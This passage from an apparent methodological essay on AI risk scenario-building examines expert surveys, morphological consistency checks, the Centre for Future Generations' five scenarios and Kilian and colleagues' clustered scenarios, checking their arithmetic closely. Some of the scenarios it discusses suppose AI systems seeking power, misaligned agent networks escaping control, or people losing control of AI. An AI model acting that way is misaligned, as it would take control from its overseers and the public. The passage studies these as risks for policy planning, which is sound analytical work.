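The survey could usefully add a conditional question, such as "If competitive dynamics have catastrophic effects by 2030, how likely is a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks?" Suppose an expert who shares the panel's average figures answers 60 per cent. The chance of both is then 0.166 × 0.6, or about 10 per cent. Subtracting this from the 21 per cent chance of a weapons catastrophe leaves an 11 per cent chance of one occurring without a catastrophic race. The chance of a weapons catastrophe if the race has no such effects is therefore 0.11 / 0.834, or about 13 per cent.

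The gap between 13 and 60 per cent still wouldn't prove that the race causes the attacks, since an international crisis might cause both. To build a pathway, analysts would also have to ask whether slowing the race would make attacks less likely, and whether the race or the attacks would come first. Asking how each of the 24 risks affects each of the others would take 552 questions per policy. Asking only about the top five would take 20, few enough for a follow-up survey.

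The public data from Saeri and colleagues can't replace these questions. If the files link each person's answers across risks and rounds, an analyst could check whether experts split into opposed camps, recalculate the results with medians and measure the effect of feedback. The analyst could also check whether experts who fear dangerous capabilities tend to fear weapons too, although at most 84 people rated both. But because the risks were rated separately, such a correlation wouldn't show that anyone expects the two to occur together.

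### The case for a ranking

The survey was meant to help set priorities, and many decisions about priorities can be made without a pathway. According to MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. If a government accepts that standard and the panel's figures, a single risk above the threshold justifies action, however it is connected to the other 23. Slattery told Burnham that the research was meant to direct attention to serious and plausible risks, not to predict that they would happen.

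Rating each risk separately also left room in the survey for questions that matter to a regulator. For every risk they knew about, experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. They rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. These questions added 28 ratings per risk to the two on severity, and the team judged that an even finer list of risks would have overburdened the panel. Hundreds of questions about links would also have overburdened it.

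A ranking is less helpful to a funder who must choose between tackling a cause and its effects. Competitive dynamics and weapons have the same mean severity, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer either. If competition makes attacks more likely, slowing it would reduce both risks, whereas better defences against attacks might not slow competition.

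## Analysts build the scenarios and experts comment

Analysts can also decide for themselves which developments belong together, write the scenarios and ask experts to comment on the drafts. To choose the combinations systematically, they can use morphological analysis, which starts with every possible configuration and removes those with incompatible conditions. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, credit the method to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Zwicky worked by hand, and the Swedish researcher Tom Ritchey later extended the method using computers.

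### The consistency check

Once the analysts have chosen the dimensions and conditions, a group checks consistency by judging whether each pair of conditions from different dimensions can coexist. Only configurations with no incompatible pair remain. In a survey-based variant, experts rate the conditions in a questionnaire and a computer combines them.

Growth, governance and relations between states have two conditions each, which gives eight configurations and twelve pairs of conditions from different factors. Suppose the group rejects pairing slow growth with an arms race, because governments would see little to race for, and pairing an arms race with strong governance, because each government would exempt its own developers from the rules.

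| Growth | States | Governance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Arms race | Weak | Survives |
| Fast | Arms race | Strong | Out: arms race with strong governance |
| Fast | Cooperation | Weak | Survives |
| Fast | Cooperation | Strong | Survives |
| Slow | Arms race | Weak | Out: slow growth with arms race |
| Slow | Arms race | Strong | Out: both pairs |
| Slow | Cooperation | Weak | Survives |
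| Slow | Cooperation | Strong | Survives |

Each of the two excluded pairs occurs in two configurations, and one configuration contains both, so three of the eight are ruled out and five remain. The only remaining configuration with an arms race also has fast growth and weak governance. An expert who expects fast growth, an arms race and strong governance will not find that future among the five, even though the group never discussed that combination as a whole.

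The check saves far more work in larger exercises. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes an example with seven dimensions of six conditions each, which yield 279,936 configurations. The group would have to judge only 756 pairs, each of which occurs in 7,776 configurations. Ritchey reports that the check can remove 90 or even 99 per cent of the configurations in a typical set.

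Ritchey advises groups to ask whether one dimension in each pair directly limits the other, and to leave the pair alone if they are connected only through a third dimension. Otherwise, groups can easily rule out too many scenarios. Suppose an analyst believes that fast growth encourages an arms race and that an arms race rules out strong governance. If she also rules out fast growth with strong governance, she removes the scenario that combines fast growth, cooperation and strong governance, even though it has no arms race and she has no other reason to exclude it.

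The group also doesn't say which condition causes which, so the writer still has to supply the order of events.

### Logical, empirical and normative incompatibility

Two conditions are logically incompatible if their meanings contradict each other. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a Swedish study of bomb shelters in which "only largest cities" contradicted the aim of giving everyone the same quality of shelter. In the AI example, analysts might define cooperation as a treaty that sets binding limits on developers, and weak governance as the absence of such limits, so no future could contain both. If cooperation meant only regular talks between governments, the two could occur together.

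Empirical incompatibility depends on what people know about the world. In a Japanese study of disaster planning, the group ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody can do that yet, although good building codes can reduce the damage. The objection to an arms race under slow growth is also empirical, so an expert could dispute it by arguing that governments race for prestige or because they wrongly expect a breakthrough.

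A normative incompatibility is a combination that could exist but that the group considers unwise or unethical. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, rejected giving rescue services expensive specialised equipment without proper training. Ruling out such combinations makes sense when a group is designing a strategy, but it would be a mistake in a set of AI risk scenarios because it would remove the harmful futures the group is supposed to study. Ritchey insists on labelling normative judgements clearly so that nobody mistakes them for evidence.

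Zwicky rated each pair as either possible or impossible. Ritchey adds a third rating for pairs that are possible but unlikely or problematic, so that a group can still consider an improbable future. He also wants an impartial outsider to lead the discussion, and the group to record its reasons for every judgement that isn't obvious, including decisions to keep a pair.

These records matter because a single judgement can remove a whole class of futures. Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes how Norwegian defence planners classified threats to their country by actor, goal, method and means. They started with 768 configurations, judged 176 pairs and were left with 12 configurations, which they grouped into six classes. One pair they rejected was a state taking military control of all of Norway, because they considered Russia the only candidate and judged that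 it lacked the capacity. This also removed every scenario in which an attacker tries to overthrow the Norwegian government, since the planners assumed that would require control of the whole territory. Johansen published the full table of judgements, so a reader who disagrees about Russia can reverse that judgement and see which configurations return.

### Nine yes-or-no parameters

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, cites the Norwegian project as a precedent for its own scenarios of advanced AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers. The team first listed 25 "parameters", its word for dimensions, that could change important decisions about investment, international agreements or safety research, then kept nine that seemed largely independent of one another and neither too early nor too late in the chain of causes.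 Job losses were too late because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, while a public backlash was too early because it would matter mainly by making other developments, such as an international agreement, more likely.

Each parameter can take only two values, yes or no.

| Parameter | Meaning of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably performs well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paying jobs |
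| Automated AI R&D | AI can make AI research and development at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know how to make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work accurately |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
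| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win the AI race |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development |

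Precise definitions make it easier to tell whether a condition holds, but giving each condition only two values leaves out intermediate cases. For example, a treaty between the United States and China alone would count as no agreement, although it might end their arms race.

Some of the discarded parameters reappear in the finished scenarios. In one, AI progress halts partly because of a shortage of good training data, which the team had set aside as too early in the chain. Another has an ending in which China invades Taiwan, which was also on the discarded list. The nine parameters therefore describe only part of what distinguishes the scenarios.

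### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of values and removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It explains four exclusions:

- Escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI R&D, because governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without very rapid progress.
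- A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead without a multilateral agreement, because companies currently lead AI development and the team assumed that both could not be true without coordination.
- Neither automated AI R&D nor scalable alignment, because alignment matters less if AI does not become highly capable.
- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse are more relevant to policymakers.

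If these were the only exclusions, 210 of the 512 combinations, or 41 per cent, would remain. The first two concern consistency and plausibility, and would leave 336 by themselves. The other two would remove a further 126 because the team considered those futures less important. Ritchey puts the usual share remaining at 1 to 10 per cent, but says scenarios of the distant future often keep many more combinations because people can't confidently rule out much.

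The Centre for Future Generations says it left out the case of harmless open-weight models because it lacked relevance, "not because it is unlikely". The choice could still mislead a government that wants to know whether to restrict such models. Applied strictly, the rule would include powerful open-weight models only in futures where people misuse AI on a large scale, so the scenarios would show the harm of allowing them more clearly than the harm of banning them. The finished stories are less one-sided. In one ending, open models keep prices low and the feared AI-designed bioweapon never appears, although many of these models are older or smaller.

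Two errors make the exclusions hard to reproduce. The code printed for the open-weight exclusion combines powerful open-weight models with missing guardrails, which would remove the misuse cases the team wanted to keep. The team also defines the narrow US lead as less than a year in the list of parameters but as at least a year in the explanation of the second exclusion. That exclusion makes sense only under the first definition, because an American developer can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China.

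The team then grouped the remaining combinations by similarity into about ten main stories, a step that relied even more on its judgement. It had expected about that number from the start because it did not want to overwhelm readers. One story had automated AI R&D, a narrow US lead and no multilateral agreement. Under the four exclusions, 24 combinations share these three features, but only some include scalable alignment or powerful open-weight models. Where the team judged that such differences would not change the story enough to matter for decisions, it merged the combinations into other scenarios. It acknowledges that some nuances were lost.

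Because several stories had the same beginning, the final version has five scenarios with two endings each:

- **Plateau:** AI progress stalls, and cheap, widely available models either prove useful or fuel a wave of cyberattacks.
- **Big AI:** A few companies dominate, and the result is either strong growth driven by AI workers or companies too powerful for governments to challenge.
- **Diplomacy:** A major AI incident slows development, followed either by licensed, controlled progress or by an unstable pause.
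- **Arms Race:** Competition between the United States and China leads either to war or to a lasting division of the world.
- **Take-off:** AI research becomes fully automated, and people either benefit from a "cognitive revolution" or lose control of AI.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its five scenarios by two variables, the speed of AI progress and how far its development is concentrated in one actor. The variables are meant as a guide for readers, and Özcan and colleagues describe each scenario's position on the two axes as approximate. Someone who saw only this presentation might think the team had started with a simple two-by-two matrix.

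### What the experts changed

The team chose experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. It reports consulting 20 experts but lists only 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. The others include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI and Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND. Kokotajlo also wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 scenario that the team used as one of its models, so his agreement with a draft would be weaker evidence than agreement from someone who had not contributed to its sources.

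The experts received the first draft in September 2024 and took part in structured feedback sessions in November. Experts who had been unavailable sent comments or joined calls between January and April 2025. The team asked whether the scenarios were plausible, what was missing and whether they represented the main actors well. Specialists also answered questions about their fields, such as biological weapons or AI development in China. The experts sent written comments and debated the drafts online. In its account, the Centre for Future Generations says the process drew on the Delphi method but does not mention anonymous ratings or summaries of the panel's answers.

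The experts' most important reported contribution concerned the arms race. The team had assumed that escalating competition between states would lead to acute conflict. Some of the feedback suggested that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so the team wrote a second ending. The team also said more about how AI would affect major economies. Other changes were responses to news. The team updated an ending of Take-off after the release of competitive Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, but did not hold another round of structured feedback.

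The team chose the parameters and removed the combinations it did not want before the experts saw a draft. It hoped that their comments on the stories would also reveal mistakes in these earlier choices. That would be hard for the experts, because they would have to notice futures the draft left out. A better test would have been to show them the list of excluded combinations and ask which exclusions they disagreed with.

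Experts had more influence over the selection in a British project. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office prepared its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Five dimensions with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Morphological analysis and a workshop exercise on how the dimensions affect one another reduced these to 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, which doesn't mean they expected any of them to happen.

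### Coherent stories with few traces

The Centre's scenarios work well as stories because one team wrote them all. Both endings of Plateau, for instance, share the same history until mid-2027. At the start of that year, the leading AI company bets on one enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints and investors leave. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and a research collective breaks its safeguards. Criminals then use uncensored versions to attack companies and local governments. A policymaker can see where the two futures separate and where she might have intervened. The team also explained why an important feature was missing from a scenario. A panel's average ratings would give her neither the sequence of events nor that explanation.

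However, readers can't tell which parts of the story came from an expert. An expert may have suggested the broken safeguards, or the team may have invented them. The team sorted the comments and drew up a list of changes, but published only a few examples. It also doesn't state which combination of the nine parameters each ending is based on, so readers can't check the finished stories against the exclusions. Readers can infer from the names of respected experts that the drafts received informed criticism, but not that any expert endorses a particular scenario.

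The team's graphs don't provide independent support either, because the team based them on the stories, with added assumptions and outside sources. For example, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The team says comparisons between scenarios are more useful than any single number. It decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted readers to think about every possibility and the decisions that lead there.

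The team calls its report a "transparent record" of its choices, not a "universally replicable method" or an academic framework, and accepts that the approach may not work for other studies. That is reasonable for a project meant to help policymakers think, but the team could make its work replicable without giving up its narrative style. It could publish every parameter value for each ending, a complete list of exclusions with reasons, and a log of expert comments showing which ones it accepted. Another team could then repeat the selection with different judgements, even if it wrote different stories.

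## Experts rate the parts and a computer combines them

Analysts can also ask experts to rate individual conditions, then use a computer to work out which ones belong together. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used this method in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* to produce four scenarios of advanced AI. All three were at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, though the study does not represent its official position. The first version came out in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT, and the journal version appeared in *Futures* in August 2023. Newer surveys, such as that of Saeri and colleagues, are now a better guide to expert opinion than the study's ratings, but an analyst could still use the method.

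Kilian, then a graduate student, recruited participants with a post called *AI Alternative Futures*. He wanted to find new combinations of developments, and perhaps entirely new scenarios, so he asked people to rate the elements of possible scenarios rather than finished ones. Ratings of single elements can in principle be combined into a scenario that nobody has thought of.

### Fourteen dimensions and 46 conditions

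Kilian and his co-authors divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, grouped into three classes: the technology itself, its social setting and the means of controlling it. Each dimension has three or four conditions.

| Dimension | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Capability | Low; moderate; "AI ecology" of many interacting systems; AGI |
| Transition | Slow; moderate and uncontrolled; moderate and competitive; fast |
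| Diffusion | Decentralised; multipolar; centralised |
| Timeline | Under 20 years; 20 to 40 years; over 40 years |
| Accelerant | Compute overhang; innovation; embodiment or new data |
| Paradigm | Current; new; hybrid |
| Race dynamics | Cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race |
| Dominant risk | Misuse; failures; structural |
| Technical risk | Goal alignment; power-seeking; inner alignment |
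| Safety techniques | Current ones suffice; new ones needed; custom ones for each system |
| Developer | Coalition of states; country; institution; individual |
| International governance | Weak; moderate; strong |
| Safety governance in the industry | Decreasing; moderate; strengthened |
| Region | US and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa or Latin America |

Under multipolar diffusion, leading companies in several countries make the important discoveries at about the same time, while under centralised diffusion a single laboratory or government programme makes them. A compute overhang exists when a new algorithm could suddenly make much better use of existing computers. Structural risks are gradual changes to society, such as institutions handing more and more decisions to machines. The inner alignment problem is that a system can learn a different goal from the one its developers trained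 it to pursue.

Kilian and colleagues give the number of conditions as 47, and in one passage as 42, but their appendix defines 46. The appendix also defines three "superintelligence scenarios" outside the 14 dimensions. In one, the internet becomes intelligent. In another, millions of AI agents spread through networked sensors. In the third, many narrow systems merge into a single superintelligence.

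Each of the three conditions for technical risk describes a serious problem that developers have failed to solve. An expert who expects developers to solve all three problems therefore has no condition to choose, and every configuration includes at least one such failure, whatever the respondents believe.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

The team approached universities with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams and organisations that study existential risk. It also contacted published machine-learning researchers and risk analysts, and advertised on AI alignment forums and at conferences. Anyone who saw the public post could take part, so the survey has no meaningful response rate. The survey ended with two questions about expertise, to help the team tell specialists from enthusiasts. It was anonymous, so these answers were self-reported.

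The team received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. Kilian and colleagues suggest that many people found impact hard to judge because it required speculation and value judgements. A simpler possible explanation is that some people were never asked about impact. In a comment on another project, Kilian mentioned a long questionnaire covering both topics and a short one covering only likelihood. If 37 people took the short version, that alone would explain the gap. Either way, a condition's average likelihood and impact ratings come from partly different groups of people.

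The wording of the task also varied. *AI Alternative Futures* asked participants to rank the conditions of each dimension from most to least plausible, and from the greatest benefit for security to the greatest danger. The questions in the study's appendix are instead how likely each condition is and what overall impact it would have on society and security. An expert who believes that strong international governance would make the world much safer might rate its impact as high, because the effect is large, but would place it at the safe end of the ranking.

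Participants could skip any question, and the post advised them to ignore those that seemed oddly worded. In a reply to a reader, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said he had learned a great deal about what not to do from this first attempt. He hoped to repeat it with a workshop but had only about six months for the project.

### What the ratings mean

The team averaged all responses for each condition, separately for likelihood and impact, on a scale from 0 to 1. It published the following values for the three dimensions it considered most important for the course of AI development.

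| Dimension | Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| | 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| | Over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Diffusion | Decentralised | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| | Multipolar | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| | Centralised | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Transition | Slow | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| | Moderate and uncontrolled | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Moderate and competitive | 0.55 | 0.50 |
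| | Fast | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Experts rated power-seeking, in which AI systems acquire resources and influence, at 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact. The team had not expected such a high likelihood. It was also struck by the low ratings for a fast transition and centralised diffusion. Together, these two conditions make up the classic story of one AI system suddenly overtaking everyone else, and the team concluded that researchers were losing confidence in this story.

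Kilian and colleagues often express likelihood ratings as percentages and sometimes call them probabilities, but the ratings do not add up as probabilities should. By definition, advanced AI is either widely available, limited to leading companies or confined to a single laboratory or government programme, so the probabilities of these three kinds of diffusion should total 100 per cent. The ratings total 153 per cent. They are better understood as positions on a scale of plausibility. Three conditions rated at the middle of the scale on average would total 150 per cent, whatever respondents believe about how AI will spread.

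The order within a dimension is more informative. Respondents as a group found 20 to 40 years more plausible than the other two periods. But the average does not show how many thought it most likely, and a rating of 0.66 does not mean they gave it a two-thirds chance.

### Fifteen million configurations and 1,120 pairs

The team next listed the conditions down the side and across the top of a table, so that each cell represented a pair. They then averaged the ratings of the two conditions in each pair. AGI, for example, had a likelihood of 0.51 and an impact of 0.74, while the competitive transition had 0.55 and 0.50. The likelihood of the pair was therefore (0.51 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.53, and its impact was 0.62, which the team rounded to 0.6. No respondent had judged how likely the two were to occur together, and averaging gave the pair a higher likelihood than AGI alone.

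The team called such pairs "scenario pairs", but the number it gave for them, 15,116,544, is the number of full configurations. Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544. These counts also match the total of 46 conditions, because 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46.

There are far fewer pairs than configurations. The 46 conditions form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs, and excluding the 54 that combine two conditions from the same dimension, such as a fast and a slow transition, leaves 981. The team distinguished pairs from configurations correctly in a small example, where four dimensions of four conditions give 96 pairs and 256 configurations. For the full model, it gave only the number of configurations and labelled them as pairs.

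The team reports that 1,120 pairs were left after it removed redundant and inconsistent ones. This is a count of pairs, while the 15 million is a count of futures, so the figures don't show that a strict consistency check reduced 15 million futures to about a thousand. The 1,120 is also more than the 981 pairs that the 14 dimensions provide.

The three superintelligence conditions probably explain most of the difference. The study's network analysis includes items called "ASI 2", "ASI 3" and "Distributed ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), so at least some of these conditions were in the data. If all three conditions formed a fifteenth dimension, each could be paired with all 46 other conditions, adding 3 × 46 = 138 pairs. The total would then be 1,119, one short of the reported figure.

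The near match suggests, but does not prove, that the team removed few pairs, if any, for having incompatible contents. If the table listed every pair twice, once on each side of its diagonal, the 1,120 entries could represent 560 different pairs, and the team would have removed about half. But the team's only example of an inconsistent pair is a condition paired with itself, whereas in the standard consistency check a group compares different conditions.

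Some pairs should certainly have been removed. "Low capability" means that AI remains roughly as capable as it was in 2022. A "fast transition" means that a system of about human ability becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. No future can contain both, so ruling out this pair would have eliminated a sixteenth of all configurations, or 944,784. Similarly, the definition of misuse as the dominant risk includes alignment being under control, but under the goal-alignment condition, alignment is a problem that nobody can solve.

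The survey had no questions about pairs, so any judgement about compatibility in such cases had to come from the analysts. Readers can see why a future is missing from Johansen's table of judgements on threats to Norway, but they have no comparable record of why a future remained in this model.

### Correlations of up to 0.994

Before forming the scenarios, the team averaged the ratings of the conditions within each dimension. For diffusion, for instance, it averaged the decentralised, multipolar and centralised ratings. It then calculated how strongly the dimensions were correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.

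Some of the correlations were very high, including 0.994 between dominant risk and technical risk and 0.993 between race dynamics and developer. The strongest negative correlation was −0.9, between accelerant and international governance. Kilian and colleagues took these figures as evidence that the conditions are interdependent, and suggested that the figures could help analysts develop indicators for monitoring AI. They also argued that a change in one condition, such as a compute overhang, could influence another, such as AGI.

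The team does not report in the study which numbers it correlated, and a reader needs to know this to assess the argument. Each data point may have been one respondent, in which case a correlation of 0.994 would mean that people who gave high average ratings to one dimension almost always gave high ones to the other. Such close agreement would be unusual for opinions about an uncertain future, particularly in a survey that its designer considered ambiguous.

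Alternatively, each point may have been an average of several respondents' ratings. The caption of one scatterplot mentions averages in bins of ten responses. If the team also used these bins for the correlations, the 79 likelihood responses would give only about eight points and the 42 impact responses about four. With four points and normally distributed ratings, two unrelated dimensions have a 5 per cent chance of a correlation above 0.95 or below −0.95. Fourteen dimensions form 91 pairs, so chance alone would produce four or five such correlations on average.

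Averaging within dimensions creates a problem even if every respondent counts separately. Suppose three experts rate two conditions in each of two dimensions as follows.

| Expert | Fast growth | Slow growth | Growth average | Arms race | Cooperation | Relations average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

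The two averages have a correlation of 1. Yet the experts agree that fast growth is more plausible than slow growth, and an arms race more plausible than cooperation, by the same margin. They differ only in how high their ratings are overall. If each expert's ratings for a dimension had to add up to 100 per cent, all three experts would have the same average and no correlation could be calculated.

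The correlations between single conditions avoid this averaging and are easier to interpret. For example, a fast transition had a strong negative correlation with a timeline of over 40 years. If the data points were respondents, this would mean that people who considered a fast transition plausible tended not to expect such a long timeline. That would be useful to know about their opinions, but it wouldn't show that one condition causes the other.

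The team also represented the conditions as a network and used an algorithm to find communities, which are groups with many links among their members and fewer to the rest. The algorithm starts with small groups and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves this division. It found two communities, one that leaned towards fast transitions and centralised diffusion and another that leaned towards slow or widely distributed development.

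In the published list, the first group includes an arms race, weak governance, power-seeking and a timeline of under 20 years, and looks like the start of a dangerous scenario. The second includes cooperation, strong governance and multipolar diffusion, and looks like the start of a safer one. Somebody would still have to choose between conflicting options to turn either group into a configuration, because the first contains both a fast and a moderate transition and the second contains both moderate and strong governance.

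### Four groups become four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues formed the scenarios by using k-means clustering to group the pairs by average likelihood and impact. They explain that many small groups would suit a detailed analysis and a few large ones would suit longer narratives, and they chose four. They report that k-means was a better fit than another clustering method they tested, but they give no figures for the comparison.

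A group of pairs is not yet a scenario. Each condition occurs in more than 40 pairs, unless the team removed many, and those pairs can end up in different groups. The team therefore matched each condition's highest score to one of the four groups, but does not explain whether "highest" refers to likelihood, impact or both.

This rule alone could not have filled the scenarios, because four scenarios with 14 dimensions each have 56 places and there are only 46 conditions. In each of the ten dimensions with three conditions, either at least one condition must appear in two scenarios or one scenario must have no condition for that dimension. The team reused several conditions. A timeline of 20 to 40 years, multipolar diffusion and monopolisation each appear in two of the scenarios below, and a Western origin appears in three.

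| Scenario | Capability | Diffusion | Timeline | Race dynamics | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Low | Decentralised | Over 40 years | Isolation | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate | Multipolar | 20 to 40 years | Monopolisation | Structural change |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | AI ecology | Multipolar, widely distributed | 20 to 40 years | Monopolisation | Misaligned networks of agents |
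| Emergence | AGI | Centralised | Under 20 years | Arms race | Power-seeking |

In Balancing Act, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic and the big technology companies lose their lead in innovation. Cyberattacks become more complex, and occasional conflicts break out. An individual or a small group finds a promising new approach to AI, possibly through quantum machine learning, but it doesn't produce advanced systems until after about 2062. The team considers this the preferable future.

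Accelerating Change is the team's middle scenario. In it, technology companies gain so much control over other industries that they begin to replace governments as the main centres of power. Society changes faster than institutions can respond, although no single AI system escapes control. Progress comes partly from AI that learns through real or simulated bodies, and safety standards are fairly good despite international rivalry.

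In Shadow Intelligent Networks, researchers discover that general abilities can arise when many limited systems communicate with one another. The danger comes from communities of agents that organise themselves in power grids and communication networks, so people can lose control even if nobody builds a single powerful machine.

The Emergence scenario begins with an arms race. Governments treat AI as a strategic asset and bring leading companies under military control or nationalise them. Current methods continue to improve until a compute overhang suddenly produces a huge gain in ability. This happens before 2042 in a secret programme in Asia, and the resulting system may seek power.

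### How closely the stories follow the ratings

The descriptions do not always match the conditions. The team's list of results gives Accelerating Change an uncontrolled transition, but the full description gives it a competitive one. These are separate conditions, both with a likelihood of 0.55, so that rating could not have decided between them. The team also describes Shadow Intelligent Networks as a low-capability future, but its definition of an AI ecology includes systems that reach or exceed human ability in several fields.

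The likelihood labels are equally hard to trace. Kilian and colleagues call Balancing Act moderately likely and Emergence less likely than the other three scenarios, but the two have the same average (0.417) on the three dimensions with published values in the table above. Balancing Act combines a slow transition (0.33), decentralised diffusion (0.49) and a timeline of over 40 years (0.43). Emergence combines a fast transition (0.45), centralised diffusion (0.38) and a timeline of under 20 years (0.42). Balancing Act may score higher on the other dimensions, but respondents considered two prominent features of Emergence, power-seeking and the arms race, likely.

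An expert who saw the finished scenarios might rank them quite differently. For example, she might consider Emergence more likely than the ratings of its parts imply, because an arms race would encourage both secrecy and speed. Respondents did not rate the finished scenarios in the study, although Kilian had tentatively planned to interview specialists to refine the results.

The search for new combinations also had mixed success. Emergence resembles the familiar story of a sudden, centralised breakthrough, and the team acknowledges that it closely modelled Shadow Intelligent Networks on *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler. Accelerating Change is arguably more novel. The team points out that scenarios of this kind rarely include embodiment as the main driver, or good safety standards amid rivalry. But a combination can be new because experts have overlooked it or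 because nobody believes in it, and the team would have to ask the panel more questions to find out which.

### Who made the five decisions

The analysts chose the dimensions and conditions before the survey began, although readers of the drafts gave feedback. They also set the number of scenarios and wrote the narratives. The experts influenced only which conditions went together, and only indirectly. Their ratings affected how the computer grouped the conditions, but the analysts had decided that similar ratings were a reason to combine conditions. The respondents were not asked about that rule and might have objected to it.

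The analysts also decided the order of events. The survey contained no questions about causes, so the ratings could not show that the pandemic would lead to isolation or that an arms race would lead to nationalisation. These links may be plausible, and the team drew on a wide range of research, but they are no better supported than the stories of the Centre for Future Generations. In one respect they have less support, because the Centre's experts commented on drafts of the stories.

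Morphological analysis usually relies on one small group of specialists in a room. Kilian and colleagues argue that this suits established problems better than a field where experts disagree deeply and knowledge is spread across many disciplines. A survey can reach people who would never attend the same workshop, and it can cover 14 dimensions rather than the two in a two-by-two matrix. But the sample had a strong Western bias, as the team acknowledges, and this may have contributed to the high rating for a Western origin of advanced AI.

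Separate ratings also keep the survey short. Rating 46 conditions for likelihood and impact takes 92 answers, and *AI Alternative Futures* described each short version as taking less than five minutes. Judging all 981 pairs at ten seconds each would take more than two and a half hours.

But no one has to judge every pair. If each of the 79 respondents had judged a different random set of 50 pairs, the team would have received 3,950 judgements, or about four per pair. That would be enough to catch obvious contradictions, such as low capability with a fast transition, but too few to settle close cases. The analysts could then have asked more people about the pairs respondents disagreed on, and removed the incompatible pairs before running the program.

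## How grouping by similar ratings changes the scenarios

Kilian and colleagues published the average impact and likelihood ratings for every condition in their model, so readers can check what the method does to the ratings. Of the calculations below, only the average for AGI with a competitive transition comes from the study. The rest use the published averages or, where they involve individual experts, invented figures.

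### The steps of k-means

*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) explains that k-means alternates between two steps. The computer assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of its items. It repeats these steps until no item changes group. The computer needs the number of groups and starting positions for the centres, and it usually picks those positions at random.

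Suppose six experts put the chance of an arms race at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, and an analyst asks for two groups with starting centres at 0 and 50. The answers 0, 10 and 20 are closer to the first centre, and the other three are closer to the second. The centres move to the averages of these groups, 10 and 40. Every answer is still closest to its own group's centre, so the procedure stops.

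The same answers produce different groups when the starting centres are 0 and 10. In the first round, only the answer 0 is assigned to the first centre. In the next round, 10 joins it, and the centres move to 5 and 35. The answer 20 is now 15 points from both centres. If the computer leaves tied answers where they are, it stops with one group of two and one of four.

K-means is designed to minimise the sum of the squared distances between each item and the centre of its group. With a single centre at 25, that sum is 1,750 for the six answers. The first division reduces it to 400 and the second to 550, so in statistical terms the two groups "explain" 77 per cent of the variance in the first division and 69 per cent in the second. Neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop before it reaches the best division. Analysts therefore usually run it from many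 starting points and keep the best result.

The study grouped pairs of conditions, each with an average impact and an average likelihood. The squared distance between two pairs is the squared difference in impact plus the squared difference in likelihood. Impact accounts for 73 per cent of the total squared spread across the 46 conditions, and likelihood for the rest. Impact therefore had nearly three times as much influence on the groups as likelihood, unless the team rescaled the ratings first, which the study doesn't mention.

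### Pairs with similar ratings and nothing in common

Two pairs can have almost the same average ratings without sharing a condition or belonging to the same kind of future.

| Pair | Average impact | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
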